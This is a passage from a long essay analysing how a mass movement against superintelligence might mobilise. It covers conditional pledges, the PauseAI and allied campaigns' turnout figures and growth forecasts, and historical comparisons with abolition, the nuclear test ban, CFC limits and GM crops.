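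### Promises that depend on other promises

Organisers can ask for conditional pledges without waiting for an accident. In the formal version, which economists call an assurance contract, people promise money or effort but owe nothing if too few sign up. Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter work like this.

Suppose five neighbours want a street lamp that costs £100 and is worth £50 to each of them. An organiser offers to install it if all five sign a contract to pay £25 each, which would leave the organiser £25 for the trouble. Carla, one of the neighbours, risks nothing by signing. But if she expects somebody else to refuse, she also expects to gain nothing, so she may not bother. If all five think this way, nobody signs and the lamp isn't installed.

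The economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a remedy in *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts* (1998). The organiser promises a small payment to everyone who signed if the contract fails. With a payment of £5, Carla's gains are:

| What the other four do | Carla doesn't sign | Carla signs the ordinary contract | Carla signs Tabarrok's contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four sign | £0 | £25 | £25 |
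| At least one refuses | £0 | £0 | £5 |

Under Tabarrok's contract, signing is better for Carla whatever the others do, which economists call a dominant strategy. All five neighbours are in her position, so all five should sign, and the organiser never has to pay the £5.

A large group can't wait for everyone to sign. If the lamp needed only four signatures, Carla would again do best to free ride and let the other four pay. But a contract with too few signatures would still attract more, because anyone outside it would gain at least £5 by joining. Timothy Cason, Tabarrok and Robertas Zubrickas tested a related idea in a laboratory study, *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (2021). Campaigns reached their targets more often when early contributors would get a bonus if the campaign failed.

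### The 100,000-person pledge

Yudkowsky and Soares's campaign uses an ordinary assurance contract, with no bonus. On its *March to Stop Superintelligence* page, the campaign asks people to promise to march in Washington for an international treaty against superintelligence if 100,000 people make the same promise. The organisers would then give at least a month's notice, except in an emergency. If the pledge never reaches 100,000, they will put their effort into other strategies.

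The pledge had 711 sign-ups in early 2026 and 1,056 on 31 May, when another 1,896 people had asked for updates without signing. In August MIRI was still inviting people to sign. If that increase took about four months, the pledge would take almost a century to reach its target with the same number of new sign-ups each month, or nearly four years, until early 2030, with the same percentage growth. Both are too slow if the shorter forecasts are right, though a famous supporter or a new accident could quickly change the rate.

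A pledge ought to help with the broken chain in Granovetter's model. A march can stall because nobody is willing to go second, but 100,000 people who sign the same promise would all go together. Somebody still has to sign early, though, when success looks unlikely. Signing takes almost no effort, so the number of signatures is probably low because few people have heard of the pledge or accept its terms. According to the pledge page, everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods, which puts off treaty supporters who think the risk is much lower. Others can't promise to travel on an unknown date.

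A rich donor could add Tabarrok's bonus, which pays signers if the pledge fails. At $10 a person, a pledge that failed with 99,999 names would cost the donor about $1 million. The bonus might also attract people who hoped the pledge would fail, or who signed many times under false names, and no court would make them march if it succeeded.

Campaigners disagree about whether to aim straight for one huge march. Those in favour argue that 100,000 people in Washington would show politicians that fear of superintelligence isn't a fringe concern, while a small march could suggest that it is. Organisers would have to recruit far beyond the existing AI safety community even to reach 10,000, so a march ten times that size might not take much more work. Celebrities may also lend their names only once, so holding a small march first could use up their support.

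The other side would start with perhaps 10,000 people in San Francisco, where many supporters already live, and use each march to recruit for the next. When Russians protested against election fraud in Moscow in December 2011, the second big rally was probably larger than the first, because people had seen that it was safe to attend. But the first had already drawn tens of thousands. Greta Thunberg's school strike for the climate did begin with one person, though it is famous because it grew, and similar protests that stayed small have been forgotten. This also weakens the worry that a small march would do harm, since a march that nobody notices does little damage.

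A better pledge could serve both plans by letting each person name the smallest crowd they would join. Suppose 3,000 people would march in a crowd of at least 1,000, another 9,000 would need 10,000, and another 40,000 would need 100,000. A pledge with a single target of 100,000 would collect 52,000 names and produce no march. If people could give their own numbers, the organisers would know that 12,000 were ready to march now, and their march might recruit some of the others.

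Small marches also teach organisers how to get permits, train stewards and keep in touch with the people who came. The pledge can stay open in the meantime. With perhaps one to four years available, doing nothing until the pledge had 100,000 names would be riskier than starting with small marches.

### Borrowing organisations that already exist

A new movement can save time by recruiting groups instead of individuals. Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, began a bus boycott in December 1955, four days after police arrested Rosa Parks. The Women's Political Council had warned the mayor of a possible boycott the year before. After the arrest, Jo Ann Robinson of the council printed tens of thousands of leaflets overnight. Churches then spread the news and helped to run a car pool. The boycott lasted over a year. It could start quickly because the organisation, the plan and the meeting places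 already existed.

AI campaigners are trying something similar. Climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and national unions launched an organisation called Irreplaceable in August 2026. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reported that by 20 October it had organised a walkout across 50 American cities and college campuses. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists partners including the Women's March, the climate group Sunrise Movement and the trade union National Nurses United. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) brought together a different mix of groups in March, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders.

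An organisation's support doesn't guarantee that its members will turn out. Union officials can quickly back a declaration, but a nurse who joined the union for better pay hasn't agreed to leave work over AI. The October walkout drew about two dozen people at OpenAI's San Francisco office.

Partners also have their own aims. Some signs outside OpenAI read "Water For People, Not Data Centers", according to KQED. A coalition against data centres, job losses and superintelligence could be much larger than one against superintelligence alone, but a company or government might win over part of it with cheaper electricity or retraining schemes. Organisers can reduce that risk by agreeing on a minimum demand before they need people to turn out.

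### Fast crowds and lasting movements

The internet lets people gather without any of these organisations. The Women's March began with a few social media posts after the American election of November 2016, and about ten weeks later millions of people demonstrated across the country. Groups once needed months to find coaches, speakers and marchers, but can now do much of that work in days.

In *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017), the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argues that this speed has a hidden drawback. Organisers of the 1963 March on Washington spent months arranging transport, food and loudspeakers, and many had worked together for years. That work taught them to make decisions and settle arguments. A movement that gathers online can form without this practice. Tufekci compares such a movement to a climber who reaches Everest with the help of guides but lacks the experience to cope when something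 goes wrong.

She also describes "tactical freeze". The protesters who occupied Gezi Park in Istanbul in 2013 had come together quickly and without formal leaders. When the government offered to negotiate, they had no accepted way to choose representatives or agree on an answer. A leaderless AI movement could have the same trouble if companies offered a six-month pause in return for calling off a strike. Somebody would have to decide whether to accept and persuade everyone else to go along.

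A large crowd may also impress politicians less than its organisers hope. In 1963 a huge march was evidence that a movement could do other difficult things, such as register voters. When a crowd is easier to assemble, politicians have less reason to assume that the movement behind it can do those things too.

Fast online action has worked when people wanted to stop a law. On 18 January 2012 Wikipedia closed its English site for a day to protest against two American bills on internet piracy, and Google collected millions of signatures. Within two days, congressional leaders postponed both bills. But the protesters only needed Congress to do nothing, and they had large technology companies on their side. People who want to restrain AI need Congress to pass a law and the government to keep enforcing it, probably against the wishes of some of the companies whose websites they use to organise.

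Tufekci doesn't claim that online movements must fail. The Women's March continued after its first day and is now a partner in the campaign against AI. A movement that starts fast can still develop habits that take longer to form, such as electing people who can negotiate, but each month it spends on this leaves less time to shape AI before superintelligence arrives.

### Using AI to find agreement

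AI might help large groups settle on a demand. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system for this, called the Habermas Machine, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Their experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain, mostly in small groups discussing divisive political questions.

Each group member first wrote a private opinion. A language model drafted several group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system then picked the draft with the broadest predicted support. Members criticised it, and the language model revised it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those written by human mediators 56% of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the discussion.

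That effect is modest, and the groups only had to agree on wording, not march, pay or give up a job. The system could still save a movement weeks of argument, because human mediators are scarce and a computer can run thousands of small discussions at once.

Taiwan has used software to run a public discussion that led to a law. In March 2024 its digital ministry texted 200,000 random phone numbers about fraudulent online advertisements and chose about 450 volunteers to discuss what to do. They met in video rooms of about ten people, and AI summarised their proposals. Taiwan passed a law against online fraud that July. The ministry already wanted to act and few voters oppose action against fraud, so the example shows how quickly a willing government can turn public agreement into law. It is much weaker evidence of what an unwilling government would do.

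For AI, an obvious use would be to find a demand that people who want a halt or a slowdown could both support. One may already exist. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. A discussion tool could help both groups decide what the standards should contain and who should check them. But in the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so a movement would probably want a mediator that none of those companies runs.

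## How large is the mobilisation over AI?

The groups that might use such tools are still small. Two people attended the first protest by PauseAI's British branch, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023, according to *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). The branch's largest march so far, in November 2026, drew between a few hundred and about a thousand people. Far more people have signed petitions, but signing takes far less time than marching, so it makes little sense to add the two counts together.

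| What people did | What it cost each of them | How many did it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the *Statement on Superintelligence* | A minute, and their name on a petition | 71,390 or 134,015, depending on the count |
| Signed up with PauseAI in September 2026 | A minute or two | Tens of thousands |
| Marched with PauseAI UK in November 2026 | Half a day and a fare | Hundreds, or about 1,000 |
| Turned up reliably when PauseAI UK asked, early 2026 | Several days a year | Perhaps 100 |
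| Helped to run PauseAI UK, early 2026 | More than three hours a month | About 20 |
| Went on hunger strike in 2025 | Days or weeks without food | A handful |

### Signatures

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked every AI lab to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. No lab paused, and Elon Musk, who had also signed, announced his own AI company four months later.

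The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* did better. The institute reported more than 15,000 signatures on 22 October 2025, the day the statement launched. It has since shown 71,390 on the statement's own site, including 5,000 collected by the campaign group Ekō, and 134,015 on its main site. The lower total is probably older, since signatures accumulate.

The institute checks email addresses, filters out duplicates and reviews names, so either total is more reliable than any estimate of a crowd's size. But even if all 134,015 signatories were American, they would be fewer than one in a thousand of the US adults who think AI is developing too fast.

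### What the campaign groups want

| Group | Started | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Utrecht, May 2023 | A global pause, under an international agency |
| Stop AI | San Francisco Bay Area, 2024 | A permanent ban on AI smarter than people |
| Stop the AI Race | By early 2026, with protests from September 2025 | A conditional pause, promised by every major lab's chief executive |
| Pull the Plug | Britain, late 2025 | Citizens' assemblies whose decisions on AI bind the government |
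| Irreplaceable | United States, August 2026 | A freeze on AI development while the public and Congress set rules |

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, put his job on hold to found PauseAI. Under its plan, an international agency would decide when developers could safely build more powerful systems. Any sufficiently large group of countries could also veto the release of a superhuman system (Miller, 2026, *One year of PauseAI UK*). Joseph Miller, who directs the British branch, expects the veto to reassure countries that fear missing out on AI's benefits.

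Stop AI is more confrontational. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and police have arrested several of them for it.

Harry Atkinson, who used to work on stories for films, and Frieda Lurken, who helped to start Extinction Rebellion, set up Pull the Plug, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. Pull the Plug's *About Us* describes the group as neither against technology nor anti-AI. It is asking for a say in the decision, whatever the outcome, through a citizens' assembly, which is like a large jury in which ordinary people hear from experts and then decide. Such an assembly could vote for faster development.

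Each group therefore needs somebody different to act. PauseAI needs governments to sign a treaty, Stop the AI Race needs half a dozen chief executives, and Irreplaceable needs Congress. A company could fully meet Stop the AI Race's demand without satisfying the other groups at all.

### Members and money

In the first half of 2026, PauseAI UK had about 20 volunteers who helped behind the scenes for more than three hours a month, and perhaps 100 who would fairly reliably come to an event when asked. Its staff and activities cost about £100,000 a year. Miller wrote that PauseAI's global organisation had paid for everything but could continue only until the end of June. By comparison, Leading the Future, an American political fund backed by AI investors, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million.

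In early September 2026 several AI researchers said publicly that AI might kill everyone, and Foot reported that tens of thousands of people signed up with PauseAI within days. Miller said the message had suddenly clicked. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the risk at more than 10% within a decade. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Irreplaceable still displays both men's statements on its walkout page.

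Few of the new supporters have marched. If 20,000 people signed up in September and 1,000 marched in November, at most one in 20 of those who signed up took part. That isn't a bad rate for a two-month-old mailing list, but it means a campaign hoping for 100,000 marchers might need two million sign-ups.

### The hunger strikes of 2025

A few people have gone as far as hunger strikes. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, an early member of Stop AI, began one outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. It lasted 30 days, according to Futurism. Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker, and Denys Sheremet began another that month outside Google DeepMind in London and stopped sooner. They demanded that DeepMind's chief executive promise a conditional pause. Stop the AI Race, which Trazzi now helps to organise, adopted that demand. In March 2026 Reichstadter joined the group's march.

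A hunger strike needs only one determined person, so it is a poor measure of how many people support a cause. But the hunger strike over AI kept a small group of campaigners together, and they organised the next, larger protest.

### Protests in San Francisco

That protest took place on Saturday 21 March 2026. *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) reported dozens of people outside Anthropic, where the march began. Stop The AI Race's event page lists 189 people as having gone. Both figures could be right if more people joined along the route, but the 189 comes from online registrations and nobody seems to have published a head count, so about 200 is a generous estimate. Trazzi called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history, and nobody seems to have contradicted him.

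The crowds in San Francisco haven't clearly grown since then. Sloan gave no crowd size for July. The September rally that Torrez covered and the October walkout at OpenAI that KQED covered each drew only about two dozen people, even though the rally came little more than a week after the researchers' warnings.

The days of the week explain part of the difference. The March and July marches were on Saturdays, the September rally was on a Thursday morning, and the walkout was on a Tuesday. Somebody who leaves work on a Tuesday may lose pay or annoy a manager, so two dozen people at a walkout can show more commitment than two dozen at a weekend march.

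The walkout also took place in 50 cities and campuses. If each site had drawn as many people as the one at OpenAI's office, the national total would have been about 1,200. Some sites may have drawn far more people or almost none, and no national count is available to check the estimate.

### The London marches

Turnout over time is best documented in London, because the same group has protested there since 2023. PauseAI UK drew about 20 people in both November 2023 and May 2024. A protest outside DeepMind in June 2025 drew between 40 and 75.

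On 28 February 2026, PauseAI marched past the offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta with Pull the Plug and other groups. PauseAI (2026) announced that more than 300 people had taken part in the largest protest ever focused on AI. Transformer reported 300 people at the peak and cited Pull the Plug's figure of 500 for the whole day, including a discussion afterwards. *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march* (Evans, 2026) describes about 100 people at the opening rally of what was almost certainly the same event. Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer's account, puts the turnout in the "thousands".

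The first three can all be true, since people arrive late and leave early. "Thousands" can't be reconciled with them and is probably wrong.

PauseAI UK marched again on 21 November, from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, filed from London by the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı, puts the turnout in the hundreds. *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, in the Caracas city newspaper Ciudad CCS, puts it at nearly 1,000. The two figures are compatible, since a turnout of 900 would fit both.

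On 5 December Pull the Plug held its own march in London. Hundreds took part, including 35 people who came by coach from north Devon to oppose a data centre, according to *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* (Murden, 2026).

### How long 100,000 people would take

Miller wrote in the first half of 2026 that attendance was doubling about every seven months. A doubling time comes from two counts:

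doubling time = months between the protests ÷ log₂(later turnout ÷ earlier turnout).

If PauseAI UK's turnout rose from 20 in November 2023 to 1,000 in November 2026, it doubled every 6.4 months on average. At that rate, reaching 100,000, the number that Yudkowsky and Soares's campaign wants in Washington, would take another 6.6 doublings, or about 42 months. London would then have its first march of 100,000 over AI in mid-2030.

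If superintelligence is four years away, a government would have about six months after such a march to decide and act, but if it is two years away, the march would come far too late.

Other reasonable readings of the same protests give very different dates. The table uses 500 for "hundreds", which is a guess, and 150 for PauseAI's share of the joint march in February.

| Earlier turnout | Turnout in November 2026 | Doubling time | First march of 100,000 |
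|---|---|---|---|
| 20 in November 2023 | 1,000 | 6.4 months | Mid-2030 |
| 20 in November 2023 | 500 | 7.8 months | Late 2031 |
| 150 in February 2026 | 1,000 | 3.2 months | August 2028 |
| 300 in February 2026 | 1,000 | 5 months | September 2029 |
| 300 in February 2026 | 500 | 11.9 months | Mid-2034 |
| 500 in February 2026 | 500 | No growth | Never |

A commenter on Miller's article made a similar objection before the November march. The commenter counted only people who came to ask for a pause and got roughly 20, 20, 40 and 150 for four protests, which doesn't clearly show attendance doubling every seven months. Miller accepted most of this and replied that nobody should take seven months as a precise figure. His point was that the protests were growing at an increasing rate.

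The November march partially tests the claim, because Miller had made it months earlier. Doubling every seven months from 300 in February gives about 710 by 21 November, and doubling from PauseAI's 150 gives about 360. Both figures are consistent with "hundreds", but so is almost any turnout between 100 and 999.

More accurate counts would solve only part of this problem. Two protests cannot show that growth is exponential, because an exponential curve can be fitted through any two points by choosing its starting size and doubling time. It takes several more protests to distinguish steady doubling from a single jump followed by a plateau, and the September surge could easily have been such a jump.

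Turnout also depends on the organisers' effort. Miller blamed a poor turnout in February 2025 on having been busy, and said attendance always depends heavily on how much work goes into a protest. PauseAI UK has since hired a deputy director and begun to schedule protests alongside conferences, which makes them easier to fill. Some of the growth may therefore come from better organising, including one-off steps such as hiring a first deputy director.

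Extrapolating from London also introduces a selection effect, because London attracts attention for the growth of its crowds. A forecast based on San Francisco since March would predict that the movement is disappearing. London's crowds also cannot keep doubling every 6.4 months indefinitely, because at that rate the whole population of the United Kingdom would be marching by the middle of 2035.

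### Why PauseAI expects to grow

Miller expects the marchers to come from people who grow worried as AI improves. He thinks the amount of evidence people need before they worry about superhuman AI follows a bell curve, and that advances in AI will give more of them enough evidence. These thresholds resemble Granovetter's, except that people respond to what AI can do rather than to how many others have joined.

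The bell curve implies that growth will slow in percentage terms. Suppose the only people worried at first are those who need at least four standard deviations less evidence than average, about 0.003% of the population. If the evidence improves by one standard deviation, the worried share rises 43-fold, to 0.13%. The next three equal improvements multiply it by 17, seven and three. For the worried share to keep doubling at a constant rate, the evidence would have to improve faster and faster. Miller expects roughly this, because AI's abilities are improving exponentially.

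He also describes a sudden route, in which an AI disaster that people survive brings a million marchers to Westminster and the prime minister agrees to negotiate a pause. The commenter put the chance of this at about 0.5%, multiplying a 50% chance that the protests keep doubling, a 10% chance of a suitable disaster and a 10% chance that the government responds. Miller put the chance of a disaster at 30%. He also objected that the last two chances aren't independent, since a disaster that frightened a million people into the streets would frighten ministers too. If the government then had a 50% chance of responding, the result would be 7.5%, 15 times the commenter's figure.

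The two disagree mainly about what a government does after a scare. PauseAI's size has little bearing on that disagreement, except that an organisation with trained volunteers could call a march within days.

### The coalition

People who fear extinction make up only part of these crowds. At the February march, a reporter from Transformer met three picture-book authors and illustrators who were angry that AI companies use their work without permission, and a musician who wanted to license AI for approved uses. Others worried about water and electricity. One speaker had won a court case against Apple over its App Store prices and hardly mentioned AI. A man with a master's degree in computational intelligence doubted that today's models could cause a catastrophe, but feared that later ones might exterminate humanity.

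Campaigners on AI's existing harms and campaigners on its future harms have often distrusted each other, each side accusing the other of distracting the public. Lurken argued that nobody has to choose between the two. Miller considered the march a success for that reason. Miller also reported equal numbers of marchers from PauseAI and Pull the Plug, though another participant thought Pull the Plug had about three times as many.

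The American coalition is similarly mixed. The partners in Irreplaceable's walkout include Stop the AI Race, the environmental group Food & Water Watch and the consumer group Public Citizen. An organiser from Stop the AI Race also spoke at the rally outside OpenAI. Irreplaceable's slogan mentions careers, backyards, privacy and lives, so people who care about only one of these can feel included.

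But a broad alliance can repel people. PauseAI UK keeps a measured tone and avoids party politics because it hopes to reach people who have never protested. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* invited supporters to march in climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union and student blocs, and one of the group's organisers told Murden that AI was "extractive capitalism at its worst". A conservative who fears superintelligence might stay away from that march. Even a chant about "techbros" in February started a long argument in PauseAI UK's group chat over whether the word did more harm than good.

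Different outcomes would also satisfy different London marchers. An illustrator might be content if she were paid for her work, and the group from Devon if planning permission were refused. A pause on training would not stop existing models from imitating illustrators. Making companies legally liable for harm could help all the marchers a little, and PauseAI UK already campaigns for such a law in Britain.

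The two groups marched together in February but two weeks apart in the autumn, both starting outside the BBC. PauseAI UK asked for a treaty to halt the most advanced training. Pull the Plug's invitation covered misinformation, surveillance, copyright and data centres, and didn't mention superintelligence. Separate marches don't prove that the groups have fallen out, and they let each group state its own demand clearly. But they also meant that ministers saw two crowds of hundreds instead of what might have been one of well over a thousand.

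### Beyond the United States and Europe

There is much less evidence of organising elsewhere. *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever* advertised protests in seven places, including Melbourne, across six countries for 21 October 2023. In May 2024 PauseAI held protests in 13 countries, including Brazil and Australia. By February 2026 it was active in more than 14 countries, so it has probably grown more within countries than by spreading to new ones. PauseAI may have only a few volunteers in a country where it is active, and turnout figures from outside North America and Europe are almost impossible to find.

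China is the most important gap in the mobilisation, since its developers are the closest rivals to American developers. It has no known comparable public campaign, and its government rarely tolerates independent protest movements. Recruiting may be hard even where protest is legal, because people in most of the countries Gallup polled feel more positive than negative about AI.

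## How long did earlier movements take?

Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK takes hope from the British campaign against slavery, which he calls "very successful, very quickly, in changing the minds of the public". Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, which quotes him, points out that the campaign still took two decades to end the slave trade and three more to end slavery. That is too slow for anyone who thinks very powerful AI is imminent. Miller and Transformer can both be right, because public opinion changed much faster than the law.

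The table dates the same four milestones for abolition and six other causes. "Real effect" means the first clear fall in whatever the campaigners opposed.

| Campaign | First public alarm | First mass action | First binding decision | First real effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British slave trade | 1783 | December 1787 | July 1788 (crowding on ships); May 1806 (most of the trade) | 1806 to 1808 |
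| Slavery in British colonies | 1823, when campaigning resumed | 1823 to 1824 | August 1833 | August 1834 (young children); August 1838 (adults) |
| Nuclear tests in the atmosphere | March 1954 | Summer 1954 | August 1963 | November 1958 (a voluntary halt, until 1961); 1963 |
| American nuclear freeze | 1980 | June 1982 | None, or December 1987 | None, or 1988 |
| Ozone-destroying chemicals | 1974 | About 1975 | June 1975 (Oregon); September 1987 (international) | About 1975 |
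| Modified crops in Europe | Autumn 1996 | April 1997 | February 1997 (Austria); June 1999 (a block on EU approvals) | 1998 |
| Autonomous weapons | November 2012 | None on a large scale | None by November 2026 | None |
| Two American copyright bills | May 2011 | January 2012 | January 2012 | January 2012 |

Mobilisation was seldom the slowest stage. Every campaign that reached mass action did so within five years of the first alarm, and several did so within one year. The time taken to reach a decision varied far more, from two days for the copyright bills to more than 18 years for the law that ended most of the British slave trade.

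### British abolition

In 1781 the crew of the slave ship Zong threw 133 Africans overboard so the owners could claim insurance for lost property. Recovered Histories' *Anti-Slavery Movement* describes the publicity that followed and a petition that 300 Quakers presented to Parliament in 1783. Some of those Quakers helped found a national committee against the slave trade in May 1787.

The public then moved faster than the committee in London expected. *The Breakthrough 1787–92* reports that campaigners in Manchester decided to petition Parliament that winter, although the committee thought the time was "not yet ripe". Discovering Bristol's *Legislation in Parliament* puts the petition at 10,639 signatures, more than a fifth of the town's population. A fifth of Manchester's population today would be about 110,000 people, not far below the number worldwide who have signed the *Statement on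 Superintelligence*.

Parliament passed a first law within months. From July 1788 it limited how many Africans a slave ship could carry, though the trade itself continued. The MP William Dolben had raised the idea in a Commons debate that May, and the prime minister, William Pitt, backed it as a temporary measure, according to UK Parliament's *The first parliamentary debates*.

Ending the slave trade took another 18 years. MPs rejected an abolition bill by 163 votes to 88 in 1791. The following year Parliament received 519 petitions, 185 of them from Scotland, according to the National Library of Scotland. MPs then voted to end the trade by January 1796, but the House of Lords postponed the matter to hear witnesses, and no law followed.

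Events abroad also worked against the campaign. Revolution in France made any popular movement look dangerous. Enslaved people rose up in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, in 1791, and Britain went to war with France in 1793. Mullen (2021), in *Henry Dundas*, adds a divided cabinet, a hostile royal family and the strength of the planters' allies in Parliament to the reasons historians give for the delay. In 1805 a bill failed for the eleventh time in 15 years.

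The breakthrough came from a change of government and a cleverly drafted bill, which ministers introduced in 1806 to stop British traders supplying slaves to foreign territories. William Wilberforce, who led the abolitionists in Parliament, paid the bill little attention in public, and opponents grasped its importance only at the last stage, according to UK Parliament's *Parliament abolishes the slave trade*. It ended most of the British slave trade. With the government's support, full abolition of the trade then took less than three months. The new prime minister, Lord Grenville, introduced the bill on 2 January 1807, the Commons approved it by 283 votes to 16, and it became law on 25 March.

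Petitions alone can't explain why Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807. UK Parliament's *What happened next* notes that historians remain puzzled about the timing. Britain's decision also didn't bind its rivals. The same source reports that slave ships landed more than a million Africans in the Americas after 1807, mainly in Cuba and Brazil.

The campaign against slavery itself also made little progress for years and then succeeded quickly. *1833 Slavery Abolition Act* (Baker, 2024) dates the campaign's return to Parliament to 1823. Over the winter of 1831 to 1832, around 60,000 enslaved people in Jamaica rebelled, and reports of the brutal response led MPs to call for immediate emancipation. Electoral reform then removed many seats that planters had controlled. In the 1832 election, campaigners asked candidates to pledge support for immediate abolition, and more than 200 who pledged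 won seats. Parliament passed the law in August 1833.

Parliament also bought off the opposition by paying slave owners £20 million, 40% of government spending that year. The enslaved people received nothing, and adults had to keep working for their former owners without pay until 1838. If the American government spent the same share of its budget compensating AI investors for a pause, it would cost nearly $3 trillion.

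### Nuclear tests and the nuclear freeze

On 1 March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific scattered radioactive ash over a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. All 23 crew members fell ill, and one died that September. Women in a district of Tokyo started a petition against nuclear weapons, and within about a year more than 30 million people, roughly a third of Japan's population, had signed it.

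A binding agreement took nine years. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain voluntarily stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958, but the Soviet Union started again in September 1961 and the Americans soon followed. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gave the American and Soviet leaders a strong reason to reduce the danger. Negotiators met in Moscow in July 1963 and finished a treaty in less than two weeks.

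They managed this by leaving out underground tests. The two sides had argued for years about how many inspectors each would admit to check for underground tests, but each could detect explosions in the atmosphere from outside the other's territory. A pause on AI training would be hard to verify, as a ban on underground tests was, because a data centre gives off no fallout that other countries could detect.

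The treaty also removed the harm people could see. Parents had worried about radioactive strontium in milk and in their children's teeth, and much of the protest faded once the tests moved underground. But the arms race went on, and about two-thirds of all American nuclear tests took place after the treaty. France and China never signed it, and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. An AI company could likewise satisfy many worried parents by making chatbots safer for children while continuing to train more capable models.

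The freeze campaign asked for something closer to a conditional pause. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, proposed that both superpowers stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. On 12 June 1982 about a million people rallied for a freeze in New York. That was roughly 0.4% of the American population, far below Chenoweth's 3.5%. That autumn ten states held ballots on a freeze, and voters in nine of them approved it.

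The nuclear freeze movement did not win a freeze. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution supporting one in May 1983, but the Senate refused to, and new American missiles arrived in Europe that November. In 1984 President Ronald Reagan won 49 states against an opponent who supported a freeze.

Three years later Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed a treaty to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives the peace movement much of the credit in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003). Reagan had first offered to give up such missiles in 1981, when huge crowds in Western Europe were protesting against them. Others credit Reagan's military build-up, or Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985 and dropped several Soviet conditions. Protest may well have made a treaty attractive to Western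 politicians, but it is hard to see how they could have got one without a new leader in Moscow, and American protesters had no way to bring that about.

### Ozone-destroying chemicals

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. Many Americans stopped buying spray cans. Oregon passed a ban in 1975, and the federal government banned most CFC sprays in 1978.

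Free riding hardly mattered here, because a person who switched to a roll-on deodorant gave up almost nothing. Even a faint sense of duty was therefore enough to satisfy Olson's inequality and make taking part worthwhile.

International limits on CFCs took until September 1987. The chemicals were much harder to replace in refrigerators, and European producers resisted controls. In May 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Twenty-eight months later, two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

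Few companies made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, endorsed international limits in 1986. Such limits would also bind its competitors and create a market for substitutes that companies had little reason to develop yet. The AI labs that want the same rules for everyone are in a similar position, except that they have no safer product to replace frontier AI. By the 1980s, scientists and diplomats were also doing most of the work on ozone, so the Montreal Protocol is weak evidence that a mass movement can win a treaty.

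### Modified crops in Europe

American soya genetically modified to survive weedkiller began to arrive in European ports in the autumn of 1996, when many Europeans no longer trusted what regulators told them about food. In March, after years of official reassurance, the British government had admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef.

Austria banned a genetically modified maize in February 1997. That April, more than 1.2 million Austrians, over a fifth of the electorate, signed a petition against genetically modified food. The British supermarket chain Iceland removed modified ingredients from its own-brand products in 1998, and its larger competitors followed in 1999. They could buy ordinary soya for slightly more, and their customers saw no benefit in the modified kind.

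Governments could act quickly because no one could sell a new genetically modified crop in the European Union without approval. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced they would block further approvals. Together they held 30 of the member governments' 87 votes, and 26 were enough to block a decision. The EU approved no new modified crop between October 1998 and May 2004.

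A movement's speed doesn't show that it is right. A 2016 review by the US National Academies of Sciences found no sign that genetically modified foods on the market were riskier to eat than ordinary ones. Europe's block on genetically modified crops also did little to stop their use elsewhere, since American farmers kept planting them.

### Autonomous weapons

Experts and advocacy groups began the campaign against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Human Rights Watch called for a ban in November 2012, and a coalition called the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in April 2013. That November, 117 countries agreed to hold talks, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Our first year of campaigning*.

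By 2017 the talks had a reputation for "aiming low and going slow", according to Human Rights Watch's *Growing International Movement Against Killer Robots* (2017). The coalition kept growing, and by 2024 it had more than 250 organisations in over 70 countries, according to Stop Killer Robots' *The story so far*. It never brought out large crowds, although 61% of adults in a 2018 Ipsos survey of 26 countries opposed the weapons. A similar share of Americans, 64%, think AI is moving too fast.

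The talks on autonomous weapons take place under a weapons convention whose members decide by consensus, so one country can block any proposal. In 2013 nobody objected to a four-day meeting of experts, because it committed them to nothing. Binding rules would have required much more of the military powers. In late 2023, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution expressing concern by 152 votes to four, but it did not limit any country's weapons.

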